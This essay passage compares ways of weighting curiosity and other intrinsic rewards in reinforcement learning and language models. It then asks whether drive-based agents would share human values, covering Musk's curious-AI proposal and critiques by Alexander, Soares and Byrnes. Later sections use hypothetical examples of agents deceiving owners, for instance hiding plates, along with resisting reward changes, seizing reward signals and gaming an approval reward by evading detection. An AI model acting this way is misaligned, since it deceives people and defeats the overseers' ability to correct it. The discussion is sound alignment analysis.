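### Capped and fading bonuses for language models

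Developers who train language models on problems with checkable answers face a similar trade-off. The model often settles too early on one way of solving problems. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a bonus based on visit counts in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). They converted each answer into a short code and counted how often each code appeared. Most answers got the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts couldn't be used to distinguish a new line of reasoning from an old one.

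They then used the model's own surprise at its answer. For an answer with T tokens, the perplexity bonus is

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

This is the average code length per token under the current policy, measured with natural logarithms. The full reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the checker's reward, and ω and α are scaling factors. The clipping ratio κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the checker's reward. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. If ω is 1 and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the bonus can't exceed a third. The table compares answers whose tokens had a typical probability of 0.9 (familiar) with answers whose tokens had one of 0.6 (unfamiliar):

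| Answer | Checker's reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Right, unfamiliar | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, familiar | −1 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, unfamiliar | −1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The cap prevents any wrong answer, however strange, from scoring higher than a right one. Without it, a model could score higher by writing improbable nonsense than by solving the problem. Confident wrong answers lose the most.

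The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 48.2 with ordinary training and 50.6 with the bonus. The gain depended on the schedule for ω. The average was 48.2 with a constant ω, 48.7 with a linear decline and 49.7 with a cosine decline. The best schedule, a staircase, kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly.

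The gains were modest and came from one small model. On each of the two hardest benchmarks, the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the gain was 2.5 percentage points, less than one problem in a set of 30. The researchers also compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, which favours the schedule that scored best. The bonus had a clearer effect on the model's confidence. During ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it stayed more confident in the right ones.

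Dai and colleagues also trained several value estimates on different parts of the data and rewarded the model where the estimates disagreed. Disagreement shrank during training, so this bonus faded without a schedule. With 16 estimates, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.6. An intrinsic reward that measures what remains to be learned can thus partly replace a schedule, whereas a reward for improbable text persists as long as the model can produce such text.

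Some methods use no checker. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds together two intrinsic rewards. The first is high when the intermediate steps of an answer already point to its conclusion, and the second is a curiosity reward for steps that the model finds unlikely. A penalty keeps a few very improbable tokens from dominating the curiosity reward. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2%, against 51.8% for one trained with correct answers. The two rewards have no explicit weights, but their scales still affect how much each one counts. Consistency can't exceed 1, while curiosity is a logarithm, so measuring it in bits (base 2) would change the balance.

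### Alternatives to adding rewards

Maximising a weighted sum of rewards rules out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot can earn 10 units of task reward, 10 units of curiosity reward, or 4 units of each. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the first two options are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), so at least one of them is always worth 5 or more. The compromise is always worth 4, so the robot will never choose it, although its owner might prefer a robot that does some of both.

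A designer can keep the rewards separate instead. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list with one number for each objective (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). The agent can then look for policies that no other policy beats on every objective, but someone must still choose among them later.

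Diminishing returns make compromises attractive. If the robot maximises the sum of the square roots of its two totals, 4 units of each are worth 2 + 2 = 4, while 10 units of one and none of the other are worth only 3.2. Diminishing returns also mean that a small error in a weight causes only a small error in behaviour. Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide, and earns 3 an hour for tasks and 2 an hour for exploring. If it maximises the plain sum, it spends all ten hours on tasks, but if the reward for exploring rises to 3.1 an hour, it explores for all ten. If the value of each activity is instead 3 or 2 times the square root of the hours spent on it, the robot spends 6.9 hours on tasks, and 4.8 when the 2 becomes 3.1. Homeostatic rewards have a similar effect, and also penalise excess.

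**Strict priority** removes the need for an exchange rate between motives. A robot, for example, could charge if its battery is below 20%, otherwise clear the table, and explore only if there is nothing to clear. EIPO's constraint works this way, since curiosity affects the choice only between policies that earn equally high extrinsic reward. But under strict priority, the smallest gain in the first priority outweighs any gain in the second. If the first priority is to make the battery as full as possible, the robot will never leave its dock, so the designer needs to set a charge level that counts as enough.

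The robot in *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration* used such a threshold to switch between practising and exploring. It practised its skills until learning progress in all of them fell below 0.1, and then a separate module used those skills to explore. In one run, the exploring module took over after episode 30 and soon reached a situation the robot had never encountered. The robot then went back to practising until it was ready to explore again. The threshold still depends on the units of learning progress.

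With **competing modules**, each motive has its own learner as well as its own reward. In 2023 Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared two simulated agents that had to keep several bodily quantities near their set points. One learned from a single overall reward. The other had a module for each need, which learned how good every action was for that need alone. This agent added up the modules' estimates and took the action with the highest total. It coped better than the single-reward agent as the number of needs grew and when the environment changed. It also explored without any curiosity reward, because it went to different places as its most urgent need changed.

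Motives still have to be weighted when each has its own module. A battery module whose estimates run into the hundreds will outweigh a table module whose estimates lie between 0 and 1. Each module's estimates may also be wrong because they are calculated as if that module alone will choose the later actions. For example, the table module may assign a high value to a position near the table even though the battery module is about to drive the robot to the dock.

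Language models can understand a request to balance several needs but fail to keep doing it. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose gave language models simple text-based tasks that involved keeping quantities near a target or dividing effort between goals with diminishing returns. The models often began well, then started maximising a single quantity, even when more of it was harmful, and usually didn't recover. In some runs they kept the balance to the end. The tests don't show whether a trained-in reward caused this. The models could also have started copying the pattern of their own recent actions, which filled more and more of their input.

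### Rewards chosen for their results

Agent57 and EIPO both judge a weight by the extrinsic reward it leads to. Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a general definition. They start from a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life, much as reproductive success does for an animal. The optimal reward function is

R* = the R that maximises the expected value of F(h)

where h is the history the agent produces when it learns from reward function R. The average runs over a range of environments, and the agent, including its learning algorithm and its limitations, stays the same. The fitness score itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can never do worse than it. It can do better, because a limited agent may become fitter by pursuing something other than fitness.

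Their first experiment used a simulated animal in a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes in different corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the animal began to open the box, so the animal had to eat immediately. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, the animal lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000.

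The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a high reward for having just eaten and a penalty for being hungry, which was smaller if a box was half open. An animal with this reward opened boxes even when none held food. By the time food appeared, it had learned where the boxes were and how to open them. It then ran back and forth between the boxes, while an animal whose reward depended only on its meals tended to wait beside one of them.

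The best reward function also balanced keeping the boxes open against eating. Some reward functions led the animal to keep both boxes open more often, but it then spent less time eating, which reduced its fitness. Similarly, too large a β keeps the robot away from the table.

A second experiment weighted the motives explicitly. An animal searched three corridors for a worm that moved to another corridor whenever the animal ate it. The reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for doing things the animal had not done recently. The best reward gave the second term a relatively large weight. An animal rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. It usually got stuck, because its world model wrongly predicted worms where it had found them before. The curiosity term made up for this fault, but it had to last the animal's whole life. A potential-based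 bonus wouldn't have helped, because its influence wears off.

On this account, the best weight for a motive depends on how long the agent lives, how well it learns and which environments it may face. An agent with unlimited time and a perfect learning algorithm would need no reward except fitness. A designer who adopts this definition no longer has to guess how much curiosity a robot needs, but must still choose F, the measure of how well the robot does over its lifetime.

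Trying 54,000 reward functions is possible only in a tiny world. In 2018 Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh showed how a program can learn an intrinsic reward gradually. The policy learns from the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward. After each update, the program calculates how a small change to the intrinsic reward would have affected the policy's extrinsic return, then adjusts the intrinsic reward in the direction that increases that return.

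Zheng and colleagues extended this to whole lifetimes in 2020. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in place during each lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit places it had not searched, although nobody had programmed a novelty bonus, and to return to the goal once it had found it. The reward also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm, so it reflected something about the task and not only the original learner. But these were small grid worlds, and the method needs many lifetimes of experience in related environments.

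### What weights do people use?

Researchers infer how a person weights different motives from the person's choices, because they can't measure the weights directly. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* treats a person walking through a virtual environment as a set of modules, such as one for avoiding obstacles and another for collecting targets. It then estimates the rewards that would best explain the person's path. The method keeps the calculation manageable, but it assumes that the person's decisions are modular.

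The evidence on curiosity suggests that people weight the same motive differently. In the monster game of Ten and colleagues, the weight on learning progress was positive for some people and negative for others. Deci's puzzle experiments also cast doubt on whether human motives simply add up.

Fitted weights are also hard to compare across studies. In most models of choice, doubling every weight along with the noise in a person's choices leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate only the ratios between weights, and even these depend on how they measured progress or novelty, so the studies don't give designers a human value of β to copy.

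### Imitation as a starting policy

Imitation can affect the balance between motives without being one of the rewards. Suppose a robot first learns by behavioural cloning to carry plates through the hall, as its owner does, and then trains on a reward of 1 for a clear table. The direct route takes 30 steps and the detour through the hall takes 35, so with γ = 0.99 their discounted returns are about 0.740 and 0.703. If the robot tries the direct route often enough, it will switch, because nothing rewards it for copying its owner. If it also received an imitation reward worth more than 0.037 for the detour, it would keep taking the detour however long it trained.

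A starting policy therefore has no weight in the final trade-off, but it strongly affects what the agent tries. In CDE, for example, Dai and colleagues set the reference-model penalty to zero, so the pretrained model was only a starting point. Training produced about 614,000 answers to some 17,000 problems, or roughly 36 per problem. If the model initially gave a correct method a probability of one in a thousand, and that probability didn't change, the method would appear at least once for only about 3.5% of problems, so training could rarely strengthen it.

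With limited training, the habits a model learned from human text can therefore last as long as if it had a reward for keeping them. The perplexity bonus counteracts this, because early in training it gives the largest rewards to correct answers to which the pretrained model assigns low probability. A reference-model penalty would have the opposite effect, because it would penalise the model for moving towards those answers. If a developer used both, the result would depend on their weights.

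## Would an agent with these motives share human values?

A designer who can't write down everything people care about might copy people's drives instead, and let a machine develop its values as a child does. The case for expecting this to work has four premises:

1. Human values grow from a few simple drives and a great deal of experience.
2. Capable agents will have the same drives, because they need them or because designers can build them in.
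3. An agent with those drives and a human-like upbringing would come to value roughly what people value.
4. It would keep those values as it became more capable.

If all four premises are true, such an agent would care about people's lives and freedom about as much as people do. The second premise looks the safest, because researchers have already built agents that explore, imitate and look after their batteries. But being able to build a drive doesn't show that a capable agent needs it. Curiosity is the drive people most often assume such an agent will need.

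### Curiosity as a drive or a calculation

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argued in 2023 that this assumption mixes up three things: behaving as curious people behave, having a drive that makes discovery enjoyable, and valuing discovery for its own sake. An AI with difficult goals needs the behaviour, because it has to notice surprises and investigate them until it has an explanation it can use. But it can do this by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do once it knows something, minus the time and resources spent finding out.

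Suppose the table-clearing robot expects a return of 0.70 if it starts work immediately. There is a 30% chance that the spare room contains a trolley, which would raise the return to 0.90, but the time spent looking would lower the return by 0.03. The value of looking is 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.03, so the robot looks. If the chance were 10%, the value would be −0.01 and the robot would start clearing the table instead. Once it knows about the trolley, it has no reason to keep looking around, while a robot with a curiosity reward might stay and open the wardrobe.

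The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that an agent trained only on task reward will learn to explore if exploring raises that reward, and otherwise won't. On this account, curiosity is useful only if the environment is too unpredictable for evolution or training to settle everything in advance, but not so random that there is nothing to learn. The agent must also be able to remember and use what it learns, and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the effort of learning.

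Robots can avoid some of the constraints that make animals curious. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but a robot cat could start with a network that other robots have trained. Robots that pool their experience can also divide up the exploration. Suppose a hundred robots in identical flats need to find which of ten cupboards holds the plates. Each picks one at random and acts as if it were certain the plates are there. The chance that they all pick wrongly is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so once they pool their results they will almost certainly have the answer, even though no single robot did anything that looked curious.

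Both arguments work better for a mature agent than for one that is still learning. The robot can calculate a trolley's value only if its world model already includes trolleys. The curious Mario agent that stopped at the pit had never seen the far side, so it couldn't have calculated the value of crossing. One reply to Soares was that a superintelligent AI could arrive at curious behaviour by planning, but a curiosity reward might be what makes it superintelligent.

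Steven Byrnes would strongly expect a huge search over reward functions, like the one evolution in effect ran, to produce an agent with a curiosity term. He doesn't think anyone will run such a search, but he expects programmers to add the term by hand because they will find they need it for training. Singh and colleagues' search supports him on a tiny scale, since the best reward for their worm-hunting animal included a large curiosity term.

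The evidence from larger systems is mixed. Curiosity helped Agent57, but curiosity bonuses with a fixed weight were much less reliable. Language models acquired most of their abilities in pretraining, without any reward for curiosity. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* takes this as evidence that built-in drives are mostly unnecessary. However, those models learned from text that curious people wrote, so their success doesn't show that an agent could do without curiosity if it had to discover everything itself.

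Byrnes thinks designers might be able to switch off the curiosity drive once an agent is clever enough to seek information because the information is useful. People do this when they read a boring book for information they need. Similarly, a chess program doesn't need a special drive to protect its queen, because it can learn when losing the queen would lose the game.

He also thinks that a curiosity drive makes an AI more dangerous. He imagines an AI that finds him in a burning house and is torn between rescuing him and watching how people behave when they are on fire. An AI that only wanted to help him would still look for exits and fire hoses, because it would need to know where they were. Giving an agent human curiosity without the other drives that keep it in check can therefore move the agent's choices further from what people want.

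### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. He launched the AI company xAI in July 2023 with the aim of understanding the universe (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). He argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

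The blogger Scott Alexander objected within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), that being interested in something is different from caring about it. Many scientists are interested in fruit flies, but their interest rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more informative than happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn faster by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Even if it began by studying happy people, it could lose interest. Alexander points out that scientists have created colonies of contented rats, learned what happens in them and gone back to less pleasant experiments.

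He also objected that other things may be more interesting than people. Musk compares people with rocks, but a curious AI would compare them with everything else it could do with the same resources, such as creating intelligent lizards. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 bits of compression progress a day by studying people, and this falls by 1% a day as it learns. If it could make a steady 200 bits a day by using the Earth for something else, studying people would yield less progress after about 160 days. A society that kept inventing things would hold its interest for longer, but an AI with Yudkowsky's encryption device could always make more progress by using the device.

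Musk still defended the idea in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that understanding the universe requires curiosity and the spread of intelligence, and that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes. He called this a matter of probability, not certainty, and didn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find robots, or whatever it could turn people into, more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of near-identical robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is a better argument than the comparison with rocks. If the AI gives up almost nothing by sparing people, they only have to be more interesting than the little it gives up, not the most interesting thing in the galaxy. A reward for compression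 progress would also favour variety, because an agent would learn very little from a thousandth copy of the same robot.

But an AI confined to Earth would give up much more by sparing people than an AI with plenty of other resources would. Musk's reply also gives little reason to expect a curious AI to protect people's freedom or happiness. When Patel observed that people don't help chimpanzees to expand, Musk answered that people have at least given them protected areas. Visitors can learn a lot from a reserve whether or not the animals would choose to live there. A curious AI might also be satisfied with a small human population, or with detailed records of an extinct one.

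Musk now stresses truth as much as curiosity. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of discovering truths.

In a video described in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, Musk still calls a maximally curious and truth-seeking AI the safest kind, but some of his other statements don't fit easily with his original plan. TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi* reports that he told the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that AI would control itself, but also suggested that companies let rivals test their models before release. Freedom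 Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he wants AI to have American values, such as freedom of thought, and accepts that these are not shared worldwide, which again raises the question of whose morality to use.

### Which curiosity would the AI have?

Musk's plan also depends on someone being able to build the right sort of curiosity. *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that human curiosity is inseparable from human values. A child may love facts about dinosaurs and hate history homework, and most people would rather hear gossip about their friends than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. To give an AI this sort of curiosity, a designer would have to reconcile different people's interests, turn them into a training objective and make sure the AI adopted it. Giving an AI human values would require the same steps, which curiosity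 was supposed to avoid.

A designer could instead define curiosity formally, for example as compression progress or information gain. These definitions are much easier to specify, but nothing in them favours people. Musk's argument depends on a curiosity that is both easy to build and drawn to humanity, and nobody has shown how to get both.

Training adds a further difficulty because many goals can produce the same behaviour. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. This AI might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, the surest way to get that knowledge would be to empty the solar system. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children make the world harder to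 know.

Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it started dissecting people. The owner of a purely curious AI couldn't do that. Musk worries that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite. Alexander replies that if this were a serious danger, a curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer boring things like moon dust to interesting ones like cities.

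*If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2025 incident as evidence that nobody can give an AI precise desires. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that an instruction can go badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about how an agent with a curiosity reward would behave, because Grok is a language model responding to a prompt.

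### What the four motives leave out

An agent could have all four motives and still be indifferent to everyone else. It might study people, copy their useful habits and protect itself from them. Sociopaths, for example, can learn a language, look after their own interests and succeed in complicated careers. Many grow up among people with ordinary values, yet they treat others callously. This is evidence against the third premise if "those drives" in that premise means only these four motives.

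Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have weak versions of two social rewards he described in 2025. Sympathy reward makes other people's happiness feel good and their suffering feel bad. Approval reward depends on how other people feel about oneself. For example, when a woman and her friend are talking and paying attention to each other, she feels good if he seems pleased and bad if he seems displeased, so she learns to want him to like her and what she does. She then feels the reward even when he is absent and she only imagines what he would think. Byrnes hypothesizes that both rewards come from a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. Sociopaths may differ from other people in further ways, such as being less easily aroused by danger, so they are not a clean test of this hypothesis.

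Most reward functions in reinforcement learning depend only on external events, such as whether the table is clear or whether someone pressed a button. Byrnes calls these "behaviourist". Approval reward also depends on what a person is thinking about, so it can reward her for a plan before she acts on it. He thinks this explains several things that a robot with an ordinary reward function would lack:

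- People take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. A robot whose designer secretly rewarded it for following rules would learn to want someone to notice it following them.
- People carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car gives up money now, but she can feel proud of her plan straight away, so she doesn't have to wait three months for her reward.
- People have desires about their desires. A person can want sweets and wish she didn't, because she would rather be the sort of person her friends admire.

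A robot that cares only about keeping tables clear has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, as Omohundro argued. But people often accept that their values will change, and Byrnes thinks this is because they admire others who learn and grow up. If he is right, the human willingness to be corrected comes from a social reward, and an agent won't acquire it from curiosity or self-preservation.

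A sufficiently good planner could get the practical benefits of approval reward without having it, by being agreeable whenever that won it allies and stopping when it no longer did. Byrnes thinks evolution gave people the reward because they are poor planners, especially when young, and without it would often not think to be agreeable or not bother. Kindness may then be like curiosity in Soares's argument, a drive that natural selection had good reasons to build into people but that capable machines would never need.

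### The "era of experience"

In 2025, David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed a different way to connect AI with human wishes. They argued that learning from human data would not take AI far beyond what people already know. They predicted an "era of experience" in which agents would learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results.

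Silver and Sutton propose agents whose rewards come from measurable effects in the world. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, the agent's reward could combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. A second learning process would adjust this combination based on how satisfied she was. Their proposal therefore doesn't rely on agents and humans having the same drives, because human feedback would keep the agent's goals close to what its users want.

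Silver and Sutton see a reward function that can change as a safety advantage. They argue that an agent told to make paperclips wouldn't have to keep going until it had used up the Earth, because people would show concern and the reward function would change in response. An agent that learns continually could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people. They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that an AI which doesn't reason as people do may be harder to understand.

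An advantage of this approach is that designers don't have to get the reward right the first time, because people can correct the mistakes they notice in time. Byrnes's critique concerns the mistakes they don't notice. He argues that such an agent would learn to want whatever usually comes just before its reward, such as a satisfied report from the user. It could get those reports by deceiving or pressuring her, and would have a reason to resist any change to its reward.

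Suppose a robot's reward is its owner's satisfaction, minus a penalty for effort. Washing the plates gives 1, minus 0.2 for effort. Hiding them in the spare room takes no effort, and gives 1 if she doesn't notice or −5 if she does. If she notices with probability p, hiding gives 1 − 6p on average, so it beats washing when p is below 1/30. After catching the robot once, the designer might raise the penalty for being caught to 20. Hiding still beats washing if p is below 1/105. Corrections make the robot honest only if its owner can keep catching it as it gets better at hiding plates.

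Patel raised this problem with Musk, who had said that reality is the best verifier because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that a rocket engine does have to work, but an AI could still lie to people about what it had built. Musk agreed that this matters, and said xAI was developing tools to trace mistakes and attempted deception inside a model.

Byrnes argues that if pressing a red button gives an agent reward, the agent will probably want someone to press the button, and may take control of it. But it won't necessarily seize the reward signal itself by cutting into the wall and shorting the wire behind the button, just as someone who understands how cocaine works may still not want to try it. A critic replied that this could easily change, because a slightly cleverer agent might shift its attention from the button to the wire. In either case, the agent isn't pursuing its owner's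 welfare.

Byrnes knows of no reward function that would reliably stop a superintelligent agent of this kind from trying to kill its programmers and users. He still guesses that one exists, because some very clever and ambitious people have good values. Silver and Sutton can reply that they propose correcting the reward function gradually, so no fixed version has to be safe forever. The two sides would then disagree about whether people could still correct it once an agent was capable enough to cause a disaster.

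### Could an agent game an approval reward?

An approval reward might discourage the robot from hiding the plates. Suppose the robot loses 0.5 as soon as it imagines what its owner would think of the plan. Hiding the plates is then worth at most 0.5, less than the 0.8 it gets for washing them, even if she would never find out. But this works only if the robot thinks about her reaction and the reward function interprets that thought correctly. A capable robot might learn to avoid such thoughts or alter the part of itself that detects them.

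One reader of Byrnes's work pointed out that approval is hard to fake among humans, because people can't edit their own minds and others usually catch impostors. An AI might be able to edit its own mind and avoid getting caught. Byrnes also has strong concerns about this, though he has no proof that an approval reward must fail.

Agents might also admire one another and ignore everyone else. When another critic asked why people don't form groups and just exchange praise, Byrnes answered that admiration matters less to people when it is guaranteed. People take a devoted friend for granted and try to impress someone whose opinion feels more important. Real deference also requires giving up something you want. If one child wants to talk about trains and the other about dinosaurs, one of them has to give way. Software agents might not have these limits unless a designer built them in.

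The reward also depends on whose approval the agent cares about. People do not care whether birds approve of them, and an AI might come to regard people in the same way. Human approval is also an unreliable guide to good behaviour. People often ignore the suffering of distant strangers and want their enemies to suffer, and a group can approve of cruelty. An agent that reproduced the human drive for approval exactly would share human values, including some that its designer might not want.

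Nobody yet knows how to write an approval reward for a machine. Byrnes says that researchers haven't worked out the details in people, and that an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Without that upbringing, even an exact copy of the reward might end up reinforcing different things. He therefore expects agents built mainly by reinforcement learning to have no approval reward unless programmers deliberately add one.

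Language models differ because they learn from records of people seeking approval and judging one another. Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had an approval reward. Optimists take this as a sign that imitation can pass on values without the drives that produced them, while pessimists think the behaviour is shallow and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't take a side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence.

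Byrnes has suggested that people might accept AIs with human-like social drives even if they couldn't predict what the AIs would eventually value, as they do with their children's generation. A critic replied that later generations have so far been able to repair their predecessors' mistakes, whereas a powerful AI could make its own permanent. The AIs might also direct their friendship and compassion mainly towards each other. Byrnes agreed that designers would have to think carefully about whom those feelings were for, and called his proposal perhaps the least bad plan available.
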